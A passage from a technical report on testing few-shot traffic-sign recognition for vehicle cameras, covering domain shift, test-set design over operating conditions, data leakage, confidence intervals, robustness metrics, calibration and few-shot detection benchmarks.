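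Support-query shift is the closest to our situation. Bennequin, Bouvier and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Few-Shot Learning and Adaptation*, define a domain as a group of images drawn from one distribution, for example everything that one person wrote by hand. Each episode has a set of classes $\mathcal{C}$, a source domain $\mathcal{D}_s$ for the support set $S$ and a target domain $\mathcal{D}_t$ for the query set $Q$:

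$$S\subset\mathcal{D}_s^{\mathcal{C}},\qquad Q\subset\mathcal{D}_t^{\mathcal{C}},\qquad p_{\mathcal{D}_s}\neq p_{\mathcal{D}_t}$$

The superscript means that only images of the classes in $\mathcal{C}$ are included. Training includes none of the test classes or test domains. A model may therefore train on episodes with one pair of conditions, such as noise and low contrast, and be tested on episodes with new classes and other conditions.

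Splitting by both class and domain wastes data, because the tester has to discard images of test classes in training domains. Bennequin and colleagues built three datasets split this way. Two consist of small photographs with digital alterations such as noise and blur, and each kind of alteration counts as a domain. One of these two has 65 classes for training, 10 for validation and 25 for testing. The third dataset contains handwritten characters, with each writer as a domain. Most writers supplied so few copies of each character that the episodes have only one support image and one query image per class.

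Bennequin and colleagues report a "considerable drop in accuracy" for established few-shot methods. Transductive methods, which look at all the query images together before classifying any, recovered part of the lost accuracy. One simple version recalculates the averages and variances that the network uses to scale its features, so that they fit the query images. Another uses optimal transport, which matches two sets of points with the smallest total distance, to align the support features with the query features before computing prototypes.

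A car would have difficulty using this because it encounters signs one at a time and must identify each one before passing it. It could collect recent frames as a batch, but these would mostly show the same sign, unlike a query set that contains every class in the task. The evidence also comes from altered photographs and handwriting, so we don't know how much accuracy a car's vision system would lose or recover in real rain.

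Bennequin and colleagues mention a more direct solution, collecting a new support set when conditions change, but object that people would have to select and label the images. For one new sign, that is a small job. Someone could photograph it at night with each camera, and the maker could add those images to the support set. The maker would still need other night images for the test.

### Turning the operational design domain into a test set

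A test for the camera can start from a list of the conditions in the ODD that affect the image. The list might include four light levels (day, dusk, lit night and unlit night), four types of weather (dry, rain, fog and snow), three cameras and three regions. Each combination is a cell, such as rain on an unlit night with the second camera in the northern region, which makes 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 cells. At 30 images per cell, the test needs 4,320 images of a class that has five training images. If those five all show dry weather in one region, at the same light level and from the same camera, they cover a single cell.

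If the camera reads all 30 images in a cell correctly, its failure rate there could still be about 10%, by the same reasoning that gave 1% for 300 images. Lowering that bound to 1% in every cell would take 43,200 images.

A test car can carry all three cameras at once, which leaves 48 combinations of light, weather and region to test. With 30 sign encounters for each combination, the test needs 1,440 encounters instead of 4,320. The three cameras also see the same sign at the same moment, so any difference between their scores can't come from the weather.

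Another option is to test only enough cells to include every pair of conditions at least once, which takes 16 cells, or 480 images. But this would leave many combinations of three conditions untested, such as rain on an unlit night with a particular camera. Rain and darkness together can produce problems that neither causes alone, for example when headlights reflect from drops on the windscreen. It would be better to use the 16 cells for early development and keep the full set for the final test.

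Some cells may be impossible to fill, such as those for snow in a region where it hardly ever falls. The tester should record these cells as untested, because otherwise an average over the remaining cells will look as though it covers the whole ODD. The maker can then exclude the untested cells from the conditions it claims to handle, or find other evidence for them.

Finding 4,320 images of a new sign is also hard. The maker can use old signs as stand-ins, with five daylight photographs of each as the support set. To test the new sign, it can have plates made from the official drawing and drive past them on a closed road. The authority publishes the design before the rule takes effect, so this can begin before the first real sign is up. The plates will be cleaner than signs that have stood by a road for ten years, so the two tests complement each other.

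Next, the tester divides the images between development and test sets. All images from one drive should go into the same set, because they share the same weather, dirt and background. No physical sign should appear in both sets, so if a sign appears in development, every image of it stays out of the test, including images from later drives.

Whether to hold out an entire camera or region depends on what the maker claims. If the maker claims only that the classifier works with its three current cameras, it may develop with all of them and test on other drives. If it also claims that the classifier will work with next year's camera, it needs at least one camera that played no part in development. Holding out one camera and one region has the same drawback as it did for Bennequin and colleagues, because it leaves only 64 cells for development and 16 in which both the camera and the region are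 new. In the other 64, only one of them is new.

Finally, the engineers fix all settings before they score the test images, including the backbone, the learning rate, the number of training steps and any threshold below which the camera gives no answer. To choose these settings, they need a separate validation set with other signs and other drives. It should contain the same kinds of shift as the test set, because settings that work best in daylight may not work best at night.

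### Real, altered and simulated images

Filling the cells with real photographs is slow, but software can make the missing ones by adding noise, blur, fog or snow to an existing photograph at a chosen strength. The label stays the same. With the 19 alterations and five strengths that Bennequin and colleagues started from, our five photographs would yield 475 test images. All 475 would show the same few plates against the same backgrounds. Because they would be altered copies of the support images, a high score might only mean that the camera recognises a photograph it has already learned from.

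Taori and colleagues tested whether robustness to such alterations carries over to natural shifts, which they define as differences between unmodified images. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. The synthetic shifts included 38 kinds of corruption, images redrawn in an artistic style, and small changes designed to fool a network. The natural shifts were seven test sets, including newly collected photographs of the same classes and similar-looking frames from videos.

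More accurate models usually do better under shift too, so Taori and colleagues first estimated how well each model should do given its ordinary accuracy. After allowing for this, they found "little to no transfer" from synthetic to natural shifts. Most techniques designed to improve robustness did not help on natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main exception, but it did not help consistently. Three models trained on much more data did one to two percentage points better than expected on new photographs, while another, trained on 300 million images, did slightly worse than expected.

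Models trained to resist deliberately misleading changes did better than expected on video frames, by an average of 6.7 points on one test set. But the training lowered their general accuracy. On the same test set, ResNet-50 models with this training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than the same network without it.

This result may not fully apply to cars, because none of the seven natural test sets consisted of road scenes in real fog or rain. Artificial fog might predict performance in real fog better than it predicts performance on new photographs of household objects. The study doesn't show that artificial images are useless, but it is a reason to check them against real ones.

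Singh and colleagues report that better pretraining and fine-tuning have since brought "remarkable progress" on natural shifts, but this progress relied on large amounts of labelled data. When they reduced the labelled data, some techniques that had improved robustness with full datasets no longer did so on every dataset. A maker with five photographs therefore can't assume that a method with good published robustness results will still be robust.

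Simulation gives more control than altering photographs. A 3D program can place the official drawing of the sign beside a virtual road and render it from any distance, in any light and with any lens, and the correct label is always known. How realistic the images are depends on how accurately the program models wet glass, the camera's sensor and the reflective surface of the plate. An image generator needs no such model, but it may change a stroke in the pictogram, so that the picture shows a different sign and the test counts a correct reading as an error.

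Testers can check any source of artificial images in cells that also have real photographs. If the camera reads 95% of signs in simulated night rain but only 70% in real night rain, the simulated score can't replace a real one in other cells. Even a poor simulation can help engineers find failures to investigate. But to use a simulation to show that there are no failures, testers need evidence that it produces the same errors as real road conditions. Agreement in dry daylight doesn't show that the simulation is accurate in snow.

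### How answers leak into a test

A test leaks if the learner, or the person setting it up, has information that would not be available in use. A test can leak even if it uses real photographs from the right conditions.

*Learning a Universal Template for Few-shot Dataset Generalization* (Triantafillou, Larochelle and colleagues, 2021) describes a leak in Meta-Dataset's traffic sign data, which contains sequences of 30 successive video frames of the same physical sign. The benchmark's example code did not shuffle the images within a class, and many research groups ran their tests that way, so an episode's support and query sets often contained nearly identical frames. The paper's own model scored 74.8% without shuffling and 58.4% with it. An older method scored 65.1% and 52.2%, so the leak did not raise all scores equally. Anyone relying on a published score for these signs, including TinyTrain's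 79.3%, should check whether the images were shuffled.

Shuffling reduces this leak but does not remove it. Suppose a class contains 30 physical signs with 30 frames each, and the tester draws images at random. With five support images, a query image has about a 15% chance of showing the same physical sign as at least one of them. With 29 support images, the average in TinyTrain's traffic-sign tasks, the chance is about 62%. Splitting by physical sign reduces the chance to zero.

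Pretraining can also expose a model to the test domain. In *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning via Multi-View Collaborative Optimization with Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn that many of the 11 datasets commonly used to test CLIP overlap substantially in domain with its pretraining images. They put together seven other datasets, including images of skin diseases, steel defects and galaxies.

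High accuracy before the model has been given any support images is one warning sign. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, CLIP identified car models with 55.6% accuracy using only the class names. Its accuracy on ten types of galaxy was 13.9%, when guessing would give 10%. With 16 labelled images per class and the paper's tuning method, the scores rose to 85.1% and 56.8%. Much of the final accuracy on cars therefore came from what CLIP had learned in pretraining, while nearly all of the above-chance accuracy on galaxies came from the labelled images and the tuning.

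Overlap between training and test classes can matter even when it is inexact. *Dataset Bias in Few-shot Image Recognition* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) found that few-shot models do better when the classes they trained on resemble the new ones, and that adding unrelated classes does not help. A maker can therefore gain from pretraining on its own archive of road signs.

However, pictures from that archive can leak into the test when the maker uses old signs as stand-ins for new ones. The backbone may have trained on thousands of pictures of the deer sign, at night and in rain, before the tester presents that sign as a new class with five photographs. No such pictures of the real new sign existed, so the test makes learning look easier than it will be. If the maker trained the backbone itself, it can remove the stand-in signs from the training archive and train again. It can't do this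 when someone else trained the backbone on images from the web, but it could invent a few pictograms, have them printed on plates and use those as new classes.

Engineers can also leak information by choosing settings based on the test score. Suppose they try 20 settings on the 30 images in one cell, and every setting has a true accuracy of 80%. If the errors are independent, the best setting will on average get almost 28 images right, or 92%. The extra 12 points are due to luck and won't carry over to the road.

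Researchers often avoid this by choosing settings on the source images. *Dynamic Distillation Network for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Recognition with Unlabeled Data* (2021) did so because it had no suitable validation set for the target domain, and the original experiments with Meta-Dataset used only ImageNet for validation. This keeps the test clean but can leave the choice nearly arbitrary. In the 2021 study with the shuffled signs, Triantafillou, Larochelle and their co-workers compared five versions of one component of their model. Validation accuracy ranged only from 77.5% to 78.1%, but accuracy on traffic signs ranged from 52.5% to 58.4%. They recommend reporting several runs instead of only the best one. For our camera, a validation set of other signs at night and in rain should also help the engineers choose better.

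Even a clean test set gradually becomes tuning data if the maker adds a sign every year, tests it on the same drives and adjusts the settings after each failure. The maker needs new drives for each final test and a record of every use of the old ones.

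## Scoring the learner and comparing candidates

Papers on few-shot learning usually report one score per method, such as 80.0 ± 0.8% over 600 episodes. An engineer choosing a learner for the camera needs to know what that score averages over, because the average can hide the result that matters for the car.

### What a few-shot score averages over

Each episode draws its own classes, support images and query images, so the 80% is an average over all three. The ±0.8 is a 95% confidence interval for the average. If the episode scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the half-width of the interval is:

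$$1.96\times\frac{10}{\sqrt{600}}\approx 0.8$$

More episodes would narrow the interval, but single-episode scores would vary as much as before. If those scores are roughly normal, one support set in twenty gives an accuracy below about 64%, which is 1.645 standard deviations under the mean. Every car ships with the same support set, so if the five photographs of our new sign happen to be a bad set, every car gets a bad classifier, however good the method is on average.

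A standard deviation of 10 points is realistic. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, fine-tuned CLIP on 600 traffic-sign episodes, each with five classes and five support images per class. They report 83.6 ± 0.85%, which implies a standard deviation of 10.6 points.

Some of this spread comes from the choice of query images rather than the support set. With 15 query images for each of five classes, the measured accuracy of a model whose true accuracy is 80% will vary by 4.6 points because of the queries alone. If the total spread is 10 points, that leaves 8.9 for the support images and the choice of classes, and the one-in-twenty figure rises from 64% to 65%. With only five query images per class, the queries account for 8 points, which leaves 6 and raises the figure to 70%. The spread in two papers can't be compared without checking how many queries each used.

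The camera's classes are fixed, so its maker wants to know how much the result depends on the support images alone. The maker can take an old sign with a few hundred photographs, set some aside as a fixed query set, and draw 100 support sets of five from the rest. Each support set produces a classifier, which the maker scores on the query set. The fifth-lowest score shows how well the classifier performs when the support set is bad. With a frozen backbone this takes almost no time, because the computer extracts the features only once. If the learner tunes the backbone, the maker needs 100 training runs.

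These stand-in sets should resemble the real one, so each should come from one camera in daylight, as all five photographs of our sign do. Five images drawn at random from the whole archive would include some taken at night and overstate how well the learner will do. On the other hand, the maker can throw out a blurred photograph from its five, which a random sampler can't do.

Few papers on new methods use many support sets. Chen and colleagues, for example, averaged each result over three runs with different random seeds. If each run draws its own support set, there is an 86% chance that none of the three sets is among the worst 5% of possible sets.

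### Episodes that share images

The ±0.8 interval also assumes that the episodes are independent, but they usually aren't, because they reuse the same images. An episode with five classes and 20 images per class uses 100 images, so 600 episodes use 60,000. A texture dataset that Lafargue and colleagues examined has 840 test images, so each appears about 71 times on average across the 600 episodes.

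With so much reuse, the interval shows how much the score would change if someone drew new episodes from the same 840 images. It doesn't show what would happen with new images, which is what a car will encounter. Lafargue and colleagues call the usual interval closed. They computed an open one by using each image at most once and stopping when the dataset ran out, which for the textures allows no more than eight episodes. These are their results for CLIP with a newly trained last layer:

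| Test dataset | Images | Episodes share images | No image used twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 840 | 79.6 ± 0.5% | 84.0 ± 4.5% |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | 75.8 ± 0.9% | 69.9 ± 5.6% |
| Traffic signs | 39,252 | 83.0 ± 0.9% | 77.0 ± 0.9% |
| Drawings | 7.7 million | 75.8 ± 0.7% | 75.5 ± 0.4% |

Over nine datasets, the open intervals were on average 3.8 times as wide as the closed ones. (The paper's sentence giving this figure swaps the two, as its results table shows.) On very large datasets the closed interval is wider, since 600 episodes use only a small part of the images.

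For traffic signs, the width of the interval hardly changed, but the average fell by six points, far outside either interval. The mix of signs may be the reason. The usual sampler picks every class equally often, but a sampler that never reuses an image runs out of rare signs early and fills the remaining episodes with common ones. This lowers the average if the common signs are harder to tell apart.

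Even the open interval is too narrow for these signs. The dataset's 39,252 images come from sequences of 30 video frames, so they show only about 1,300 physical signs. Two frames of the same physical sign are not independent evidence, even if each frame appears only once, so a tester should sample physical signs instead of images.

Wider intervals make it harder to tell two methods apart. Lafargue and colleagues recover some of the lost precision by giving both methods the same episodes and analysing the difference between their scores in each one. This paired test works because an episode that is hard for one method tends to be hard for the other. On traffic signs, the scores of two methods had a correlation of 0.675. If both have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 14.1 points on separate episodes and 8.1 on shared ones:

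$$\sqrt{10^2+10^2-2\times0.675\times10\times10}\approx 8.1$$

The paired test needs about a third as many episodes for the same precision. Out of 135 comparisons between methods, 57 were conclusive with open intervals alone and 94 with paired tests. Using fewer query images per class left more images for further episodes, which raised the number of conclusive comparisons to 97. With five support images per class, the intervals were narrowest at about five query images per class, rather than the customary 15.

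On traffic signs, the usual analysis put a fine-tuned DINO (a network pretrained on images without labels) significantly ahead of CLIP with prototypes, but the paired test without reuse put it significantly behind. Lafargue and colleagues conclude that the method that does better on one dataset can do worse on the distribution behind it. The change in the mix of signs could also explain the reversal, because pairing doesn't change the average difference between two methods. Before comparing learners, an engineer should therefore decide how often each sign ought to appear in the test.

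In paired comparisons on the same backbone, Lafargue and colleagues found fine-tuning significantly better than methods that need less computation in 4 of 36 cases and worse in 14. In the TinyTrain experiments, tuning the whole network more than doubled accuracy on traffic signs, but that small backbone started with much weaker features than CLIP's and DINO's. Fine-tuning's performance also depends heavily on its settings, so neither result settles whether to fine-tune a small backbone trained on a maker's own archive of signs.

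### Effective and relative robustness

Researchers compare models under shift by measuring their accuracy on familiar (in-distribution, or ID) images and on shifted (out-of-distribution, or OOD) images. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on familiar images and 75% on shifted ones, and another that scores 90% and 76%. They call the first more robust because its accuracy drops by 5 points rather than 14. But the second is the better choice for a car because it is more accurate on both kinds of images.

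Their measure of robustness is meant for judging techniques, and it allows for ordinary accuracy, as the last section mentioned. They plot the two accuracies of many ordinary models against each other and fit a line, which gives the shifted accuracy $\beta(x)$ to expect from a model with familiar accuracy $x$. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats that expectation:

$$\rho=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}})$$

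The points lie closer to a straight line on the logit scale, where $\operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. This stretches the differences near 0% and 100%, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for as much as going from 50% to 67%. With slope $w$ and intercept $b$, the line is:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\beta(x))=w\operatorname{logit}(x)+b$$

Suppose the slope is 0.9 and the intercept is −0.5, and our camera is 80% accurate in daylight. The logit of 0.8 is 1.386, so the line gives a logit of 0.9 × 1.386 − 0.5 = 0.748, or 67.9% accuracy at night. If the camera reads 70% of signs correctly at night, its effective robustness is 70 − 67.9 = +2.1 points.

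Relative robustness, written $\tau$, is a model's shifted accuracy with the technique minus its shifted accuracy without it. If the untreated camera read 72% of signs at night, $\tau$ is −2 points. If that camera was also on the line, it read 83.3% in daylight, so the technique lowered accuracy by 3.3 points by day and 2 points by night, even though $\rho$ is positive. This combination occurred in practice on one set of video frames, where the models in the last section that had trained on deliberately misleading images had a positive $\rho$ and a negative $\tau$.

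Taori and colleagues therefore require both $\rho$ and $\tau$ to be positive to call a technique useful. For our camera, $\tau$ matters more because it compares two models that the maker could ship. $\rho$ also depends on how well the line fits. If ordinary models typically lie two points above or below it, a $\rho$ of +2.1 is weak evidence that the technique helps.

### Robustness with few training images

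For the low-shot test mentioned in the last section, Singh and colleagues trained models on roughly a thousand to a few tens of thousands of labelled images from three datasets:

- ImageNet has 1,000 classes of everyday photographs, and the training subsets had one, five or about 13 images per class. The shifted images were sketches, artistic renditions, objects in odd positions, newly collected photographs and images that had fooled an earlier network.
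- iWildCam contains pictures of 182 animal species from automatic cameras in the wild. The subsets had 1,370, 12,973 and 25,931 images, and the shifted images came from other cameras.
- Camelyon contains small images of tissue that may or may not include a tumour. The subsets had 3,000, 15,000 and 30,000 images, and the shifted images came from another hospital.

These subsets are small only by the standards of the field. Camelyon's smallest subset still has 1,500 images in each of its two classes. In the main comparisons, only the ImageNet setting with five images per class matches our five photographs.

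Singh and colleagues first trained a new classifier on top of each frozen backbone. The table gives accuracy on familiar images and then on shifted images, averaged over the three subset sizes. CLIP can also classify without training images by matching an image to the class names, which is called zero-shot use.

| Dataset | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP, new classifier | DINO, new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
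| ImageNet | 67.9% / 57.4% | 50.8% / 27.5% | 56.7% / 22.0% |
| iWildCam | 9.7% / 16.8% | 23.8% / 19.1% | 27.4% / 19.8% |
| Camelyon | 50.5% / 51.6% | 84.9% / 77.3% | 86.9% / 84.3% |

CLIP learned from about 400 million captioned images and DINO only from ImageNet, yet DINO scored seven points higher on shifted tissue images and slightly higher on animals. On everyday photographs, CLIP did best without any of the training images. A maker that picked its backbone from ImageNet results would choose CLIP, but the tissue and animal results don't suggest that CLIP would be the right choice for signs.

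The study then tried several techniques for improving robustness. LP-FT trains a new last layer, then the whole network. WiSE-FT averages a network's weights from before and after tuning. Model Soups averages the weights of several networks tuned with different settings, and RobustViT trains a network to rely on the object instead of the background. Singh and colleagues also counted starting from CLIP as a technique.

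On Camelyon, LP-FT and WiSE-FT improved a DINO model's accuracy under distribution shift when trained on the full dataset, but reduced it when trained on smaller subsets. LP-FT raised this accuracy by 8.6 points with all 302,436 training images and lowered it by 1.0, 4.4 and 2.5 points with 3,000, 15,000 and 30,000 images, respectively. WiSE-FT raised it by 10.1 points with the full dataset and lowered it by 0.7 to 2.3 points with the subsets.

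In other cases, a technique helped only when there was less training data. On iWildCam, LP-FT made almost no difference to MSN, another network pretrained without labels, when trained on the full dataset, but gained 6.2 points with 25,931 images. On ImageNet, WiSE-FT slightly lowered MSN's accuracy under shift with all the training data, but raised it from 24.2% to 29.1% with five images per class. A published gain can therefore disappear, shrink or grow when the training set is small, so the maker has to test the technique at the training-set size it will use.

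Some of these differences may be due to chance. When Singh and colleagues trained CLIP with LP-FT twice on 3,000 Camelyon images, accuracy was 87.6 ± 0.7% on familiar data and 80.8 ± 6.6% on shifted data, where ± is the standard deviation over the two runs. On a dataset with that much variation, a one-point loss in a single run is weak evidence of a real difference. The variation in shifted accuracy did not show up in the familiar accuracy.

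The line for $\beta$ also fitted Camelyon badly. Its coefficient of determination ($R^2$), the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for, was 0.50 there, compared with 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.96 on iWildCam. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend relying on $\tau$ for Camelyon, since it doesn't need the line. $\rho$ can mislead even when the line fits well. On iWildCam, zero-shot CLIP had an effective robustness of +8.5 points, but its shifted accuracy was 23.2 points below that of MSN trained on the full dataset.

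Only WiSE-FT with CLIP improved robustness on all three datasets at every size, and Singh and colleagues call averaging weights promising. But on Camelyon they chose the mixing weight using familiar images, and the best value was 1, which means using the tuned network alone. That network reached 87.7% on shifted tissue images, while an even mix reached only 60.0%. The Camelyon result therefore supports tuning the whole of CLIP, starting from a classifier built from the class names, rather than averaging weights.

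The study dates from 2023 and doesn't include newer backbones such as DINOv2. Its smallest network has 21.7 million parameters, about 47 times as many as the MCUNet that TinyTrain ran on.

Later work mostly agrees that broad pretraining doesn't guarantee robustness to distribution shift. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP on only natural photographs or only artistic renditions. Its performance on the other kind of image fell to about the level of networks trained on ImageNet, which means that much of CLIP's usual robustness comes from training on nearly every kind of image. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the standard tests are too easy for such models, possibly because the test images or similar ones were in the pretraining data. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested several shifts at once.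 Large pretrained models did well on controlled datasets but often had limited success on real-world ones.

Newer backbones aren't better on every dataset either. With five images per class, Lafargue and colleagues found that a fine-tuned DINOv2 outperformed CLIP on most of their datasets, but on traffic signs it was 4.2 ± 0.8 points behind CLIP with a newly trained last layer.

### Predicting shifted accuracy from familiar accuracy

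Sometimes the maker has to choose a model without labelled images of the shift, for example before the first winter in a new market. The easy solution is to pick the model that does best on familiar images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argue in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that a method for handling new domains is incomplete without a rule for choosing the model. They compared methods under equal conditions on seven datasets and found that carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as methods designed for new domains.

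Good evidence supports choosing candidates by familiar accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and found that on many datasets familiar accuracy predicts shifted accuracy almost perfectly. On the probit scale, which is close to the logit, the $R^2$ of the fitted line was 0.996 for newly collected ImageNet photographs, 0.984 for satellite images from later years and 0.990 for small photographs with artificial fog. Changing the architecture, the settings or the length of training only moved a model along the line.

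This also held for less training data. Miller and colleagues trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, some as small as 1%, or about 50 images per class. The models were less accurate but stayed on the same line. If the same applied to signs, the engineer could rank learners in daylight and expect the ranking to hold at night. To predict night accuracy, they would still need labelled night images to fit the line, but these could be images of old signs.

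Miller and colleagues also found that the linear relationship did not hold for some artificial alterations, such as random pixel noise, or for Camelyon. Among models that were 95% accurate on tissue from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%, so accuracy at familiar hospitals was almost useless for predicting accuracy at the new one.

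Higher accuracy on familiar data can also go with lower accuracy on shifted data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks pretrained for Camelyon and repeatedly retrained only the last layer, for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all cases, longer training raised familiar accuracy and lowered shifted accuracy. The pattern was clearer in a second group of classifiers trained to rely on different features. It disappeared when they kept only the models with ten passes and put all ten networks in one plot, which they think is why earlier studies missed it. They found inverse patterns to varying degrees in four of five other datasets.

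This happens because a network can use features that help on familiar images and mislead on shifted ones. The plates of our new sign are fresh from the factory, while most deer signs have stood outside for years, so a classifier could learn that a clean, bright triangle means the new sign. This shortcut would work well on daylight photographs taken in the first month, but later the classifier would misread dirty plates of the new sign and freshly replaced deer signs. A classifier that had learned the shortcut better would be more accurate on familiar images and less accurate on images taken a few years later.

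Two further papers suggest conditions under which the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy fails. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen and three co-authors, 2025) argues that many popular benchmarks don't contain the kind of shift in which a shortcut becomes harmful. If so, the strong correlations on those benchmarks show that the tests are mild, and we can't conclude from them that shortcuts are rare on the road.

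Averaging can hide failures too. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted datasets for groups of related test images where the positive correlation breaks down. They found such groups, and the correlation often came from pooling different images. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* describes the result for chest X-rays. Some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of the patients at another, while average performance there still looked good. Because the search targeted these groups, it shows that they exist but not how often a tester would encounter one.

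Small differences in accuracy on familiar images are a poor guide to accuracy under shift, even where the two generally rise together. *Beyond Class Tokens* (2025) compares six ways of adapting CLIP to ImageNet with 16 images per class. The most accurate method on familiar images was also the most accurate on new photographs and on sketches. But four of the methods were within 0.7 points of each other on familiar images, while their accuracy on sketches ranged from 33.0% to 35.7%.

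Other methods estimate accuracy from unlabelled images taken under the shifted conditions, using the model's confidence, the agreement among several models, or changes in the mix of predicted classes. *ODP-Bench* (2025) benchmarks many of these methods. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticizes existing methods for relying on evidence from the model under test. If wet plates make the camera confidently read the new sign as a deer, its confidence will not reveal the mistake. The paper adds a large, more general model as a second source of evidence. This model can run on a server, where its size doesn't matter.

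For our camera, the engineer can usually avoid the problem by comparing learners on the validation set of old signs at night and in rain. Daylight accuracy is still useful for discarding learners that fail even in daylight, but a difference of a point or two is no reason to prefer one of the rest.

### Worst cells, missed signs and confidence

The average score over all test images can be high even if the vision system fails in one condition. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) demonstrates this with coloured digits. Ordinary methods were accurate on two groups of test images where colour was a useful clue, but poor on a third where it was misleading. Some benchmarks therefore score a model by its worst group. Miller and colleagues, for instance, scored models on satellite images by their accuracy in the worst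 region.

The lowest score among the camera's 144 test cells is partly due to chance. Suppose the camera's true accuracy is 90% in every cell and each cell has 30 independent images. The worst cell will most likely have eight errors, an accuracy of 73%. A difference between two learners' lowest scores may therefore be due to chance.

To check whether a low score reflects a real weakness, the engineer can collect new images for the worst few cells and score those separately. If rain on an unlit night scores 73% again, the weakness is real, but if it scores 90%, the first result was probably chance. The engineer should replace the old score with the new one, not average the two, because the cell was picked for its bad result. To compare learners, it also helps to pool related cells, such as all those with rain at night, and run a paired test on the same images.

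Accuracy also counts two kinds of mistake together. The camera can miss the new sign, or it can report the new sign when it sees something else. The tester should report recall, the share of new signs that the camera reads correctly, separately from the share of old signs that it mistakes for the new one.

Misreading even a small share of old signs as the new one can matter, because the new sign is rare. Suppose a fleet passes 10,000 warning signs and 100 of them are the new one. If recall is 90% and the cameras misread 1% of the old signs as the new one, they report the new sign correctly 90 times and wrongly 99 times, so more than half of these reports are false. An episode with equal numbers of images from each class would not show this.

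A classifier's score also leaves out signs that never reach it. In many systems, a detector first finds the sign in the full picture and crops it. If the detector finds 95% of new signs at night and the classifier reads 90% of those correctly, the system reads only 85.5% of the new signs. Testing the classifier on images that people have already cropped would give 90%, because it leaves out the detector's misses. The tester therefore has to start from the full picture and count every sign on the road, including those the detector missed.

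The maker can trade one kind of mistake for another by having the camera stay silent below some confidence. This works only if the confidence means something. A model is calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, and likewise at other levels. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the readings into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

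$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of readings in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose the camera makes 60 readings at 95% confidence, of which 54 are right, and 40 at 70% confidence, of which 32 are right. The first bin is off by 5 points and the second by 10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points. The formula treats both errors alike, although the camera was overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second. Overconfidence is more dangerous for a camera that acts on its readings. The new sign also contributes very little to an ECE over 125 classes, so it needs a separate ECE.

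A prototype classifier's confidence depends on the scale of its features. In the earlier example, the model recognised a dirty deer sign with a probability of 83%. If the backbone doubled every feature value, the squared distances to the prototypes would quadruple. The nearest prototype would be the same, but the probability would rise to 99.8%. The engineer can correct the scale by dividing all distances by a constant chosen on validation images. These should include images taken at night and in rain, because a constant that suits daylight may leave the probabilities too high in the dark.

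Tuning can make calibration worse without much effect on accuracy. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results for CoCoOp, which adapts CLIP by learning part of its text input. On classes that were not in the tuning data, CoCoOp averaged 73.4% accuracy over ten datasets, compared with 74.3% for zero-shot CLIP. Average expected calibration error (ECE) was 5.6 points with tuning and 4.4 without. On types of aircraft, ECE rose from 6.6 to 10.9 points, while accuracy fell by only 2.4 points. Comparing the two by average accuracy would show little difference, but a confidence threshold set before tuning would no longer let through the same share of errors.

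## What tests on road scenes have found

Tests on driving data score either a perception component, such as a detector that finds signs in images, or a whole driving policy, which turns camera images into steering or a planned path. A policy can stay in its lane without recognising any signs, so its score in rain is weak evidence of how well our camera would read a pictogram in rain.

### Detecting rare objects from a few examples

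A detector draws a box around each object and labels it with a class. To add a rare class, engineers usually pretrain the detector on common classes and then use the few labelled examples to retrain its last layers, which predict the class and adjust the box.

The usual score is average precision, or AP. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the labelled box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. AP averages the detector's precision (the share of its boxes that are correct) over all levels of recall (the share of objects it finds), so an AP of 45 out of 100 doesn't mean that the detector finds 45% of objects. The same position error reduces overlap more for small objects. If a distant sign measures 10 by 10 pixels and the detector's box is the same size but two pixels off both sideways and vertically, the overlap is 64/136,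 or 47%, below the common minimum of 50%.

*Revisiting Few-Shot Object Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Madan, Peri and colleagues, 2023) builds a few-shot benchmark for object detectors from nuImages, a collection of road scenes with 18 labelled classes. The rare classes include strollers, debris and things that people push or pull, such as carts. In the table, GLIP is a detector that takes class names as text, and MQ-GLIP also takes example images.

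| Detector | Examples per class | AP, all classes | AP, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional few-shot detector | 5 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Same, with more pretraining and a CLIP classifier | 5 | 15.1 | 4.3 |
| Same, with more pretraining and a CLIP classifier | 30 | 17.2 | 4.8 |
| GLIP | 0 | 17.0 | 8.4 |
| MQ-GLIP | 10 | 21.4 | 10.3 |
| Winner of the 2024 competition | 10 | 45.4 | 20.2 |

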